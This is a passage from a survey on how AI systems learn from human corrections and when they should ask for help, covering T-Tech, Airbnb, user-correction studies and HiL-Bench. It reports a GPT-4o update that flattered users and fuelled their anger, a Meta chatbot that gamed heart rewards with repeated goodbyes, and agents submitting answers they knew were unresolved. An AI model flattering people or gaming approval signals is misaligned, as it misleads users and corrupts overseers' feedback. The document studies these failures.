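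The limit of one half depends on the staff member guessing at random. If they always assume that the order hasn't shipped, the system can hand over only the unshipped orders, and they will get every one right. The system guesses on the others, and the total rises to 75%.

The example also requires that the person can't see the information the machine has. Support staff usually have the customer's record open, so handing them the case usually loses no information. Asking has a greater advantage over handing over the case when the expert gets only a brief question, or when the machine has found a pattern in the data that a person would miss.

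Pugnana and colleagues also derive the best rule for choosing which cases to ask about, given that the person can help with at most a share β of them. The system asks about the cases where the combined model's expected error is furthest below that of the machine alone, up to the limit. With β = 20%, the person helps with the fifth of cases where their input reduces the expected error most, or with fewer if it wouldn't help in that many. This resembles the earlier rule (q − p)L > c, except that q is now how often the combined model is right after receiving the person's input, instead of how often the person alone is right.

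They tested both approaches on about 4,400 chest X-rays, each labelled for four conditions by at least three doctors, and used those labels to simulate the expert. Asking was no better than deferring when the expert gave only a verdict of healthy or not, but it was up to about 5% more accurate when the expert gave a probability for each condition. These probabilities were the shares of doctors who had reported each condition, while the simple verdict was a random draw based on the same shares. The probabilities therefore reflected several doctors' opinions, so some of the gain may come from consulting more people rather than from asking a better question.

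### Operators who approve a model's actions

In recent deployments, language models draft the reply or the next step, and employees decide whether to use it. Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, describe such a system at the company T-Tech, with real operators and customers. The operators chat with customers and click through procedures, such as credit requests, in the same software. The company introduced the system in three stages:

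1. The software records what operators see and do, usually for at least a week. A language model with 7 billion parameters learns to predict their next action.
2. The model suggests actions. It can move between screens by itself, but an operator has to accept or correct anything that affects the customer, such as sending a message or closing the chat.
3. A second model, the critic, learns from these decisions to predict whether an operator would accept an action. The system carries out actions that score above a threshold and passes the rest to an operator, then continues from wherever the operator leaves off.

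The company sets the threshold so that operators would accept a required share of the approved actions, for example 90%. The critic was trained explicitly on human decisions, but in an offline test it was only somewhat better than the first model's own confidence at identifying acceptable actions, with a precision of 74.7% against 70.8%.

T-Tech then assigned customers at random to different workflows and measured how many seconds operators spent on each customer:

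| Comparison | Customers per group | Before | With automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators working without the model | 15,500 | 227 s | 139 s |
| The company's scripted chatbot | 77,000 | 125 s | 105 s |
| Same system, but an operator confirms the end | 17,000 | 188 s | 150 s |

The first saving is 39% and the second 16%. Borovkov and colleagues report the third as 25%, but the times they give imply 20%. In all three tests, T-Tech's evaluators, who did not know which workflow they were scoring, found no significant difference in how well the customer's problem was resolved. The company did all the measuring itself, but random assignment and blind scoring make this stronger evidence than most companies publish.

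The system completed 45% of sessions without an operator, including some in which the customer stopped replying and may have given up. If each customer had one session, operators spent an average of 253 seconds on each of the remaining 55%, slightly more than the 227 seconds they spent per customer without the model. The saving in operator time would then come entirely from the sessions completed without an operator, while the rest were harder or took longer because an operator had to step in halfway.

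The system can also return to human supervision. The company trains separate models for each type of request and monitors customer satisfaction and operators' corrections. If a measure gets worse for one type, automation stops for that type, operators go back to approving every important action, and their decisions become new training data. The restaurant agent trained with dropout had no step for bringing its teacher back.

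### When a correction isn't a correction

Operators accepted 92% of the model's suggestions to transfer a chat and 87% of its clicks, but only 51% of its messages to customers. The messages were better than their acceptance rate implies. Borovkov and colleagues had people review samples from 9,370 rejected suggestions of all kinds, and estimated that 37.2% had been acceptable. In those cases, operators had added a softer phrase, made an optional check or followed another valid procedure. The model was wrong in 43.2% of cases. Most of the rest had mixed causes, and in 6.9% the model lacked something it needed, such as a picture the customer had sent. If 37.2% of the rejected messages were also acceptable, about 69% of all the suggested messages would have been good enough to send.

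This is a problem because the critic learns whether an operator would accept an action, instead of whether the action is right. It will call an operator as readily for a harmless difference in style as for a mistake. Borovkov and colleagues suggest more detailed feedback, such as "acceptable with minor edits", and better operator training.

It also affects how the model should learn from corrections. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) tests three options with simulated users. A model can imitate the edited text, learn to prefer it to the original draft, or receive a reward based on how much the user changed. T-Tech tried the first two with its operators' corrections. Adding 40,000 corrected actions to 170,000 ordinary ones raised the model's accuracy from 14.9% to 25.7% on cases that operators had previously rejected, and left its accuracy on ordinary cases almost unchanged.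 Training the model to prefer the operator's action to its own lowered its accuracy on ordinary cases by 6 to 7 points, depending on the method.

The noisy rejections probably explain part of this. If an operator replaces an acceptable message with a friendlier one, a model trained by imitation learns the friendlier message, but a model trained on preferences also learns to avoid the acceptable one. Borovkov and colleagues add that operators often replaced a message with a click, so the model could satisfy the training objective by clicking more.

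### Feedback on every case at Airbnb

Airbnb's support staff gave much more detailed feedback. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 40 employees in the United States handled more than 5,000 cases over a messaging channel. For each case, a language model wrote two replies based on documents it had retrieved. The employee chose the better reply, explained why they would or would not use it, judged whether the documents were relevant and added any that were missing. Staff gave feedback on every case, whether or not the model was likely to be wrong, so the system had no rule for when to ask.

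The company previously collected similar judgements afterwards, in spreadsheets, and needed three months for each update. With live feedback, it could retrain within weeks. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for the original models and for models trained on each kind of feedback.

| Measure | Original | Feedback after the fact | Live feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents among the first 75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
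| Share of the first 8 documents that are relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

About 60% of the improvement in helpfulness came from retraining on the older kind of feedback, and the rest came from the live system. This split may overstate the live system's contribution, because the test cases also came from that system. Other language models scored helpfulness, and they agreed with the company's experts about 80% of the time. The staff's behaviour is more direct evidence. They preferred the retrained model's replies in 60% of comparisons, against 33% for the original, and the share of replies they adopted rose by 4.5%. Airbnb made all these measurements itself.

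Zhao and colleagues report that the employees, who gave feedback on about 11 cases a day, stayed about as productive as their coworkers. This is surprising because the four steps took about 10 minutes per case in total, or nearly two hours a day, after the most extreme times were removed. Staff may have been doing something else for some of that time with the form open. The paper names fatigue as a risk and proposes shortening the forms and concentrating requests on cases where the model is uncertain. The second change would bring back an asking rule.

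Most of the feedback didn't have to be given during the conversation. In a test with about 2,000 cases, reviewers found judgements about replies and documents just as reliable when staff gave them afterwards. Only reports of missing documents became less reliable, with agreement falling from 76.5% to 63.9%, perhaps because people forget what they looked up. Staff on a busy live chat could therefore report missing documents during the conversation and give the rest of their feedback after the customer has gone.

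Another Airbnb system uses corrections within the same case. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes case notes during the conversation. Staff can edit a note at any time, and the model receives the edited version before writing the next one, so it does not repeat the error. The edits are also used in later training. The company compared trial sites with its other sites before and after the launch, and found that handling time fell by 3% overall and by up to 9% in complex cases, with no measurable change in customers' ratings. But training on the edits raised the overall quality score of the notes only from 0.879 to 0.885, so most of the time saved probably came from staff not having to write the notes themselves.

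## Users who tell the agent what it should have said

Users as well as support staff correct dialogue systems. Users often do so without being asked, and they know what they wanted. "No, I meant Tuesday" is much more useful than a low rating because it identifies the mistake and supplies the right value. Three research systems collect such corrections on different schedules. One gets a comment on every answer, another gets a correction on every turn of a fixed number of dialogues, and the third asks only when the user seems dissatisfied.

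### Comments on every answer

*Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2016) examines what the film-question student could learn from comments, before the same group let it ask for help. The student answers immediately and the teacher responds to every answer, so there is no asking rule. In the main simulated task, a program plays the teacher. If the student answers "Billy Madison" when asked who acted in *Licence to Kill*, the teacher replies that the answer is Timothy Dalton. The teacher always praises a right answer, but gives a reward for it only half the time.

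Li and colleagues compared two ways of learning from this feedback. One, reward-based imitation, trains the student to repeat the answers that earned a reward and ignores everything else, including the comment about Timothy Dalton.

Forward prediction instead ignores the rewards and trains the student to predict the teacher's comment. This improves the answers because the prediction depends on the same probabilities the student uses to choose them. The student computes a probability for every possible answer, then adds a signal that marks the chosen one, multiplied by that answer's probability. Once the student has learned that a strong signal goes with praise, a probability of 0.7 for "Billy Madison" makes it predict praise. The teacher's actual comment is a correction, so training lowers the 0.7.

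Both methods need variety in the student's answers. Under reward-based imitation, the student can get stuck on a few answers unless it sometimes picks one at random. Forward prediction can fail because the student answers too well. Li and colleagues showed this with short stories and questions about where a character is. In each round, the student answered a full set of questions and then trained on the teacher's responses.

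| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-based imitation | 74% | 87% | 90% | 96% | 96% | 98% |
| Forward prediction | 99% | 96% | 100% | 30% | 100% | 29% |
| Forward prediction, balanced comments | 99% | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Both methods together | 99% | 96% | 97% | 95% | 94% | 97% |

By the third round, the student using forward prediction answered almost everything correctly, so nearly all the comments were praise. A network can predict such comments by always outputting praise, whatever the answer was, and accuracy collapsed to 30%. The wrong answers then drew corrections again, and accuracy recovered until the next collapse. Balancing prevents this by sorting past comments into groups and training equally on each. Answering at random half the time also worked, but no real user would tolerate it.

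In a second experiment, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote film questions and then commented on 10,000 of the student's answers. The student had already trained on 1,000 questions with known answers. Li and colleagues calculated the rewards themselves from the correct answers.

| Training | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|
| First 1,000 answers only | 33.3% |
| Plus a reward for every right answer | 37.5% |
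| Forward prediction from comments | 35.8% |
| Both methods, without new rewards | 43.1% |
| Both methods, with every reward | 44.1% |
| Ordinary training on 5,000 correct answers | 42.9% |
| Ordinary training on 10,000 correct answers | 47.6% |

Adding the rewards to the comments gained only one point. The 10,000 comments helped about as much as 4,000 extra correct answers. That is impressive for free text, but it is a slightly odd way to reduce the need for correct answers, because the workers could see the correct answer when they wrote their comments. A real user who asks who directed a film usually doesn't know the answer.

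Comments help the student more when they supply the correct answer. When Li and colleagues replaced the workers' comments with simulated ones that only indicated whether the student was right, the combined method reached 38.2% without rewards. It reached 47.3% when the comments supplied the answer after every mistake.

### Correcting the record, then rating the dialogue

Users are better placed to correct a system that is booking something for them, because they know their own goal. In *Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback*, Liu, Tür and colleagues (2018) used such corrections to train a system that books cinema tickets. The system first learned from 100,000 example dialogues by predicting the user's goal and the next system action on each turn.

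Good agents rarely make mistakes, so a system that learns from their dialogues gets few examples of how to recover from one. Suppose the system records the wrong date and asks about showings on that date. The user's confused reply is unlike anything in the training data, which makes another mistake more likely. Suppose the system errs on 5% of familiar turns and 50% of unfamiliar ones, and that after one error every later turn is unfamiliar. In an eight-turn dialogue, it makes 0.97 errors on average, compared with 0.40 if errors had no effect on later turns.

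The system's record of the user's goal was completely right 84.6% of the time in a test on fixed dialogues, but only 50.5% of the time in live conversations with a simulated user. The drop was partly due to compounding errors and partly due to the simulated user phrasing things in ways the system had never seen.

Liu and colleagues addressed this with two stages of teaching:

1. The system holds conversations using its own policy. After each turn, the user corrects any mistakes in the record of the goal, for example by changing Monday to Tuesday. The corrected dialogues join the original examples, and the system retrains on all of them. The new examples cover exactly the situations that the system's own mistakes lead to.
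2. After 500 or 1,000 such dialogues, the corrections stop. From then on, the system learns by reinforcement from one result at the end of each dialogue, worth 15 points for success and 0 for failure, minus 1 point per turn.

Corrections come first because they show which value was wrong and when. A failed booking gives the system one number for a whole conversation, so it has to find the mistake by trial and error. A system trained from scratch on only these end-of-dialogue results still rarely succeeded after 10,000 dialogues. But corrections take a lot of work. At roughly eight turns per dialogue, 500 dialogues require the user to check the record about 4,000 times, and the method assumes an expert user who will do it.

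After 500 corrected dialogues, the record was completely right 67.5% of the time, up from 50.5%. Reinforcement learning then raised this accuracy and the success rate further. It worked better when training on the end-of-dialogue reward updated the whole network, including the part that interprets the user's words, than when it updated only the policy.

The simulated user supplied all the corrections and results, although the paper's title refers to human teaching. People only judged the system after training. Mechanical Turk workers read 100 dialogues from each version and scored every system turn from 1 to 5. The average score was 3.99 after training on the example dialogues, 4.38 after 1,000 corrected dialogues and 4.60 after reinforcement learning. The first score is suspiciously high for a system whose record was completely right only half the time. Scoring each turn separately probably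 hides how often a few bad turns ruin the booking.

### Asking only when the user seems dissatisfied

Neither of these systems decides when it needs help. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a "self-feeding" chatbot that does. It makes small talk by picking replies from a stock of about 128,000. After each user message, a separate network estimates how satisfied the user is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The threshold is 0.5:

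- Above it, the conversation continues, and the user's message becomes a training example of what a person would say at that point.
- Below it, the chatbot apologises and asks, "What should I have said instead?" It stores the answer, clears its memory of the conversation and asks for a new topic.

The second kind of example trains the chatbot to predict the correction it would get, which extends forward prediction. All the training is supervised.

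Crowdworkers chatted with the bot and supplied 60,000 training corrections. In a sample of 200, only 53% were replies that the bot could have used word for word. Others were suggestions, instructions such as "answer the question about having children!", or lists of options. Hancock and colleagues cleaned up none of this. They tested whether the chatbot could pick a person's actual reply out of 20 candidates:

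| Examples added | Starting from 20,000 human exchanges | Starting from 131,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 44.7% |
| 60,000 messages from satisfied users | 35.4% | 45.0% |
| 60,000 corrections | 37.8% | 45.8% |
| Both | 39.7% | 46.3% |

Corrections are clearly better training material than ordinary messages. On average, 20,000 corrections helped about as much as 60,000 ordinary messages, presumably because each correction addresses a mistake the chatbot made. But the benefit shrank from 9.4 points to 1.6 when the chatbot started with plenty of human conversation. Training on the chatbot's own replies, even those that seemed to satisfy the user, made it worse. With 20,000 human exchanges, accuracy fell from 30.3% to 22.7%.

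Hancock and colleagues tested how well different triggers for asking detected replies that users had rated as bad. The satisfaction network, trained on only 1,000 rated examples, caught 84% of the bad replies, and 84% of its alarms were right. Asking when the chatbot was unsure what to say caught 99% at its best setting, but 61% of the alarms were false, so this rule was probably little better than asking every time. At a stricter setting, half its alarms were right, but it caught only 4% of the bad replies.

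As with the restaurant student's split votes, uncertainty here can mean that several replies would be good, such as "Yes, I love seafood!" and "Yuck, fish is gross". The satisfaction network also has an unfair advantage because its input includes the user's reaction, and a reaction like "What are you talking about?" is an obvious sign of trouble. Since that reaction comes only after a bad reply, the rule can't prevent the first one, though it can prevent a second.

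Asking for corrections also interrupts people often. The first 40,000 corrections came from 17,250 conversations of ten turns each, which is more than two requests per conversation. Paid workers will answer, but ordinary users might leave. Hancock and colleagues did not measure whether people enjoyed talking to the improved chatbot more.

### How often people correct language models

Developers hardly need to ask users to correct today's language models, since users do it anyway. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 108 real conversations. The conversations came from WildChat, where people used GPT models for everyday tasks, and LMSYS, where people mostly came to compare models. In the WildChat sample, 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth turn onwards contained feedback. Most of it was negative, and people rarely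 praised a response.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort the messages in a million WildChat conversations. In about 27% of the messages, users tried a request again and added some feedback, while only 1% were praise. Automatic sorting is unreliable, however. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that Liu, Zhang and Choi had labeled as containing feedback.

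These corrections are hard to use, partly because many of them don't correct a mistake. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the first recipe was fine, and the model shouldn't learn to make every pasta vegan. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a language model to filter out such cases and kept only 47.9% of the feedback as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question.

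The second problem is that some users want things the model shouldn't do. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users tried to get the model to go further by praising it for complying with requests it should have refused.

### Does training on corrections help?

Liu, Zhang and Choi took responses that users had complained about and had GPT-4o-mini write new ones, either from the original request alone or with the complaint in view. They then trained two smaller models on 20,000 of the new responses. MT-Bench consists of 80 short, two-part questions, and WildBench of longer and more complex requests from real users. These are the scores for training on WildChat:

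| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Responses written without the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Responses written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Most of Mistral's improvement comes from copying a stronger model. Users' complaints helped on short questions and hurt on long ones. One explanation from Liu, Zhang and Choi is that WildBench requests already state what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

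Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the scoring is at fault. They had two models revise responses from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. Gemini 3 Flash resolved 70% of the complaints without seeing them and 89% when it could see them. The much smaller Qwen3-8B resolved 26% and 53%. For cases where only the revision made with the complaint had solved the problem, they asked a stronger model which revision was better. It chose the successful one in 34% of Gemini's cases and 54% of Qwen's, with ties counted as failures. In a related test on responses with planted errors, revisions made without the complaint contained more changes of style, which seemed to sway the judge.

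This is a problem for anyone who uses a language model to decide whether feedback helped. But the evidence from real conversations is weaker than it looks, because a human annotator agreed only slightly better than chance with the automatic check of whether a complaint had been resolved (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement). For the planted errors, agreement was good, at 0.81, and the results were in the same direction. Gemini fixed 86.3% of those errors without feedback and 95.6% with it.

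Biased judging also can't fully explain the mixed training results, because GPT-4 judged both benchmarks for Liu, Zhang and Choi and favored the complaint-trained models on only one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models, so their experiment shows only that a complaint helps repair the response it refers to, not that it improves later ones.

Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on users' corrections and report large gains. The model rewrote its response using the user's follow-up message, then learned to prefer the new version to the old one. It also received a summary of each user's tastes. On held-out WildChat conversations, it beat the original ChatGPT response 52.0% of the time, compared with 32.5% before training and 46.3% for a model trained on rewrites made without the feedback. Ten people preferred the trained model's responses to the original Llama's in 72.6% of comparisons.

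Jin and colleagues used reward models to discard poor examples, including rewrites that scored below the original response. The gain was 23.4 points with this filter and 2.5 without it. This makes filtering the best-supported remedy for noisy corrections, although it relies on the kind of automatic judge that Don-Yehiya and colleagues distrust.

On general benchmarks, the feedback contributed very little. The model trained on users' corrections won 35.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, and the one trained on rewrites made without those corrections won 34.7%. This partly reconciles the two sides, because corrections seem to teach a model more about what particular users like than about how to answer other people's questions.

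Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to learn from follow-up messages without rewriting anything. Suppose a user wants a yes or no to whether water is wet, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they asked for yes or no only. The method shows the model the complaint and recalculates how probable each word of its original answer would now be. Each word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word) gets the score

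A = ln(probability with the follow-up / probability without it).

If the probability of "water" falls from 0.6 to 0.1, its score is ln(0.1/0.6) = −1.8, and training makes the word less likely in that position. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.8 to 0.9, its score is +0.12. When the follow-up is unrelated, such as an arithmetic question after a request for an email, the probabilities hardly change and the model learns almost nothing.

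After training on 14,000 conversations selected for feedback, Qwen3-8B improved on all five benchmarks, for example from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 14.0% to 15.5% on hard maths and coding requests. With randomly chosen conversations, its AlpacaEval score rose only to 50.7%, and its score on the hard requests fell to 13.4%. Selection therefore helps here too, but the method loses fairly little without it. The method doesn't distinguish honest users from manipulative ones, and Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that people could use it to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour. They suggest adding principles to the prompt that presents the follow-up, but did not test this.

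### When approval teaches flattery

A written correction at least gives a developer something to check, whereas a thumbs-up records only approval, which people also give to flattery. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

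OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and the use of newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company calls this an early assessment and has not published an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

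Testing each signal separately can miss such a problem. Suppose the main reward scores an honest response 0.3 points higher than a flattering one, and three new signals each score the flattering response 0.12 points higher. Adding any one of them leaves the honest response ahead by 0.18, but adding all three puts the flattering response ahead by 0.06, so training pushes the model towards it.

Users' ratings were also part of the safety check. In a trial before the release, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, as we should expect if it had learned to please them. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery among its release checks and went ahead because the users had responded well.

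Collecting more ratings helps against careless answers like those in the restaurant phone system, but not against a shared bias. If most people prefer replies that agree with them, more ratings only reinforce the model's tendency to agree.

Meta measured a similar effect in a live product. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which chatbot messages would receive a heart from the user. They combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tried different weights for it on real users:

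| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The model learned to say goodbye, and at the highest weight it sometimes did so turn after turn while the user was still talking. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages, a tiny gain for such a large drop in helpfulness.

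Keeping the weight low has the most direct evidence as a remedy. With a weight of 0.1, Han and colleagues saw no repeated goodbyes, though "bye" still appeared almost three times as often as before and the model asked about half as many follow-up questions. Filtering the training data worked less well. The reward model gave lower scores to justified refusals because users rarely like them, and removing unsafe examples barely changed this, so the separate safety reward had to compensate.

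OpenAI's remedies mostly concern testing. It promised to check for flattery before each release, let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users' ratings are good, give more weight to hands-on testers, and try some models on volunteers first. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to use training and instructions to steer the model away from flattery. Neither post gives results for these measures, although the testers' unease before the April release is a reason to listen to them.

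Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers any training on thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Han and colleagues would keep using approval, but they propose counting a heart only if the response also has a high helpfulness score. That should stop a model from earning hearts with needless goodbyes, but they have not yet tried it.

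## Language-model agents trained to ask people for help

Users can correct a chatbot only after it has made a mistake, but an agent that writes software or queries a database can ask for help first. However, it may not discover that the request left something out until it is halfway through the job. HiL-Bench, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, tests whether agents notice such gaps and ask about them. To build it, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026, *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*) took 300 tasks from existing benchmarks, half in software engineering and half in databases, and had annotators introduce 1,131 gaps.

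Each task has three to five gaps. Of these gaps, 42% are missing facts, such as the definition of "quick" in a question about "quick pit stops". Another 36% are ambiguous phrases, such as "countries in the Middle East". The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request about schools in northern California that names schools in the south. The annotators rejected any gap that an experienced developer could fill by guessing.

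The agent can ask for help through a tool called ask_human, but a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, handles the questions instead of a person. The model compares each question with a list of the planted gaps. If the question targets a gap, the tool returns the answer that human annotators wrote in advance. Otherwise, it returns only "irrelevant question". One question can fill at most one gap.

Most gaps become apparent only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the written request.

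### Ask-F1

An agent can fail by asking too little or too much, so Trinh and colleagues combine two measures. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a gap. Recall is the share of the gaps that the agent asks about. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each fill a different gap. Recall is 4/5 = 80% and precision is 4/50 = 8%, so Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.80 × 0.08 / 0.88 = 14.5%. The ordinary average of precision and recall would be 44%, which is far too high a score for an agent that asks 46 useless questions.

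Ask-F1 can also favour an agent that fails its task. With five gaps, an agent that asks four perfect questions and misses the fifth gap gets 89%. One that fills all five gaps with ten questions gets 67%. But an agent can't pass a task without filling every gap, so only the second agent has a chance. Trinh and colleagues therefore also report the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of three attempts:

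| Model | Databases, told everything | Databases, must ask | Gaps found | Software, told everything | Software, must ask | Gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |

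These figures come from the results table. The paper's text gives slightly different best scores with the tool, 38% for databases and 12% for software.

The steep falls are partly due to compounding. If Opus 4.6 finds each gap in a database task with probability 0.612, independently of the others, it finds all four in 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts 36% of the time, close to its actual 39.3%. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 gives less than 1%, well below its actual 17.3%, so the gaps it found must have been concentrated in certain tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex asked only roughly one question per database task, which can't be enough when a task has at least three gaps.

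Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench*, a summary for Scale AI's blog, stress that in 45% of one class of failures, Claude recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. The figure comes from 20 failures on database tasks in which the agent had no way to ask for help, so it is less damning than it sounds. When the agent could ask, the share was 40%, or eight of 20 database failures.

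### Newer models ask better

All four of these models are now out of date. On Scale AI's leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the best agents in early December 2026 were Muse Wonder 1.0, which solved 79.7% of tasks, and Claude Fable 5.2, which solved 77.3%. The two are effectively tied, since the margins of error are about 4 points. GPT-6 Astra solved 65.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 59.0%.

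The same leaderboard gives Opus 4.6 a score of 38.3%, but the paper gives it 24% for both kinds of task combined, so scores from the two sources shouldn't be compared directly. The best score on the leaderboard is about twice that of Opus 4.6. Trinh and colleagues chose tasks so that at least one model could solve roughly 90% of them when told everything, so the leading agents have probably closed most of the gap to that level. However, the leaderboard ranks agents by tasks solved, so an agent can climb it by asking more questions as well as better ones.

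### Paying for useful questions

Trinh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to ask questions. The agent received a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap, and lost 0.1 for each one that was irrelevant or repeated an earlier question. At the end of the task, it also received a reward equal to the fraction of gaps it had found, but no reward for solving the task.

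In a task with four gaps, a question that fills a new gap is worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55. If it does so with probability p, asking pays when

0.55p − 0.1(1 − p) > 0,

that is, when p is above 0.1/0.65, or about 15%. This is a generous threshold. An agent could find all four gaps with 4 useful questions and 22 useless ones before its total reward fell to zero. Four useful questions and no others would earn 2.2, so training still favours precision, but the penalty for a useless question is small compared with the annoyance it would cause a busy engineer.

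An agent that never asks also scores zero. Trinh and colleagues give the final bonus only if the agent finds at least one gap, which they say prevents it from learning to stay silent. But this condition changes nothing, because the bonus depends on the share of gaps found, which is already zero for an agent that finds none. If fewer than about 15% of an untrained agent's questions find a gap, it would score higher by not asking.

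The reward in *PACT*, for robots that help people with household tasks, does penalise silence. The robot earns 1 for correctly not asking and loses 1 for failing to ask when it should have. If a question is needed with probability n and the penalty for asking is c, asking earns n − c on average and silence earns 1 − 2n, so the robot should ask when n is above (1 + c)/3, which is 40% if c is 0.2. This reward also teaches the robot to recognise when a request is already complete. HiL-Bench can't teach that, because every task has at least three gaps, so an agent could learn to always ask something.

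Elfeki and colleagues report that training raised Ask-F1 by 28 percentage points on database tasks and by 17 on software tasks, and that the trained model solved more tasks. Training on one kind of task also improved questions on the other, though by less. They conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve by itself, rather than just learning tricks specific to databases.

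Transfer between database and software tasks is good evidence that the skill is fairly general. But there were only 30 test tasks of each kind, and both used the same annotation rules and the same Llama model to judge questions. Part of the transferred skill may be knowing which questions Llama accepts. A real colleague would answer some vague questions and get tired of others.

This reward also requires annotators to list every gap. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) avoids this by scoring each clarification by how much it informs the final answer, measured as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. If a reply made the correct answer four times as likely, such a score would be ln 4, or about 1.4. An agent that never asks gets no such scores to learn from, so the method adds a bonus for asking about ambiguous requests. Someone still has to label which requests are ambiguous, but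 doesn't have to list what is missing from each.

The order of questions matters too, since people may stop answering. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trained one version of Qwen3-8B with a simulated user who answered a fixed number of questions, and another with a user who might leave at any time. Suppose three questions are worth 5, 3 and 1 points. If the user always answers all three, any order earns 9 points, so the agent has no reason to ask the most valuable question first. If the user is equally likely to leave after the first, second or third answer, asking them from most to least valuable earns (5 + 8 + 9)/3 = 7.3 points on average, while the reverse order earns (1 + 4 + 9)/3 = 4.7.

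### Many agents, one person

In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang and colleagues study several agents that share one person and can also look for answers themselves. In their example, a manager's agents each handle one purchase, and each is missing a requirement, such as the latest acceptable delivery date. In each period, an agent can search old records for the requirement or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also submit a question to the manager, who is only sometimes available. Delays, searches, interruptions and answers all carry penalties.

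Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records contain the requirement, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of succeeding, the second 21% and the third 14%, because each failure makes it more likely that the records don't contain the requirement. For an agent with no other work left, Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy is to ask a person after a certain number of failed searches.

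The agent can keep searching after it asks for help. Suppose the manager is available half the time, and the penalties are 1 for each period of delay, 1 for each answer and 0.1 for each search. If the penalty for interrupting the manager is at most 1.5, the agent should ask immediately and keep searching while it waits, until five searches have failed. If it finds the requirement first, it withdraws the question. If the penalty for interrupting is 8, it should search three times before asking.

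An agent with other work to do may need to ask more often. In one of their examples, an agent with nothing else to do should search first, and it needs the manager half the time. An otherwise identical agent with one unit of work left should ask at once, because an answer can arrive while it works, and it needs the manager 75% of the time. A company that judged agents by how rarely they interrupt people would prefer searching first in both cases, although it is the worse policy in the second.

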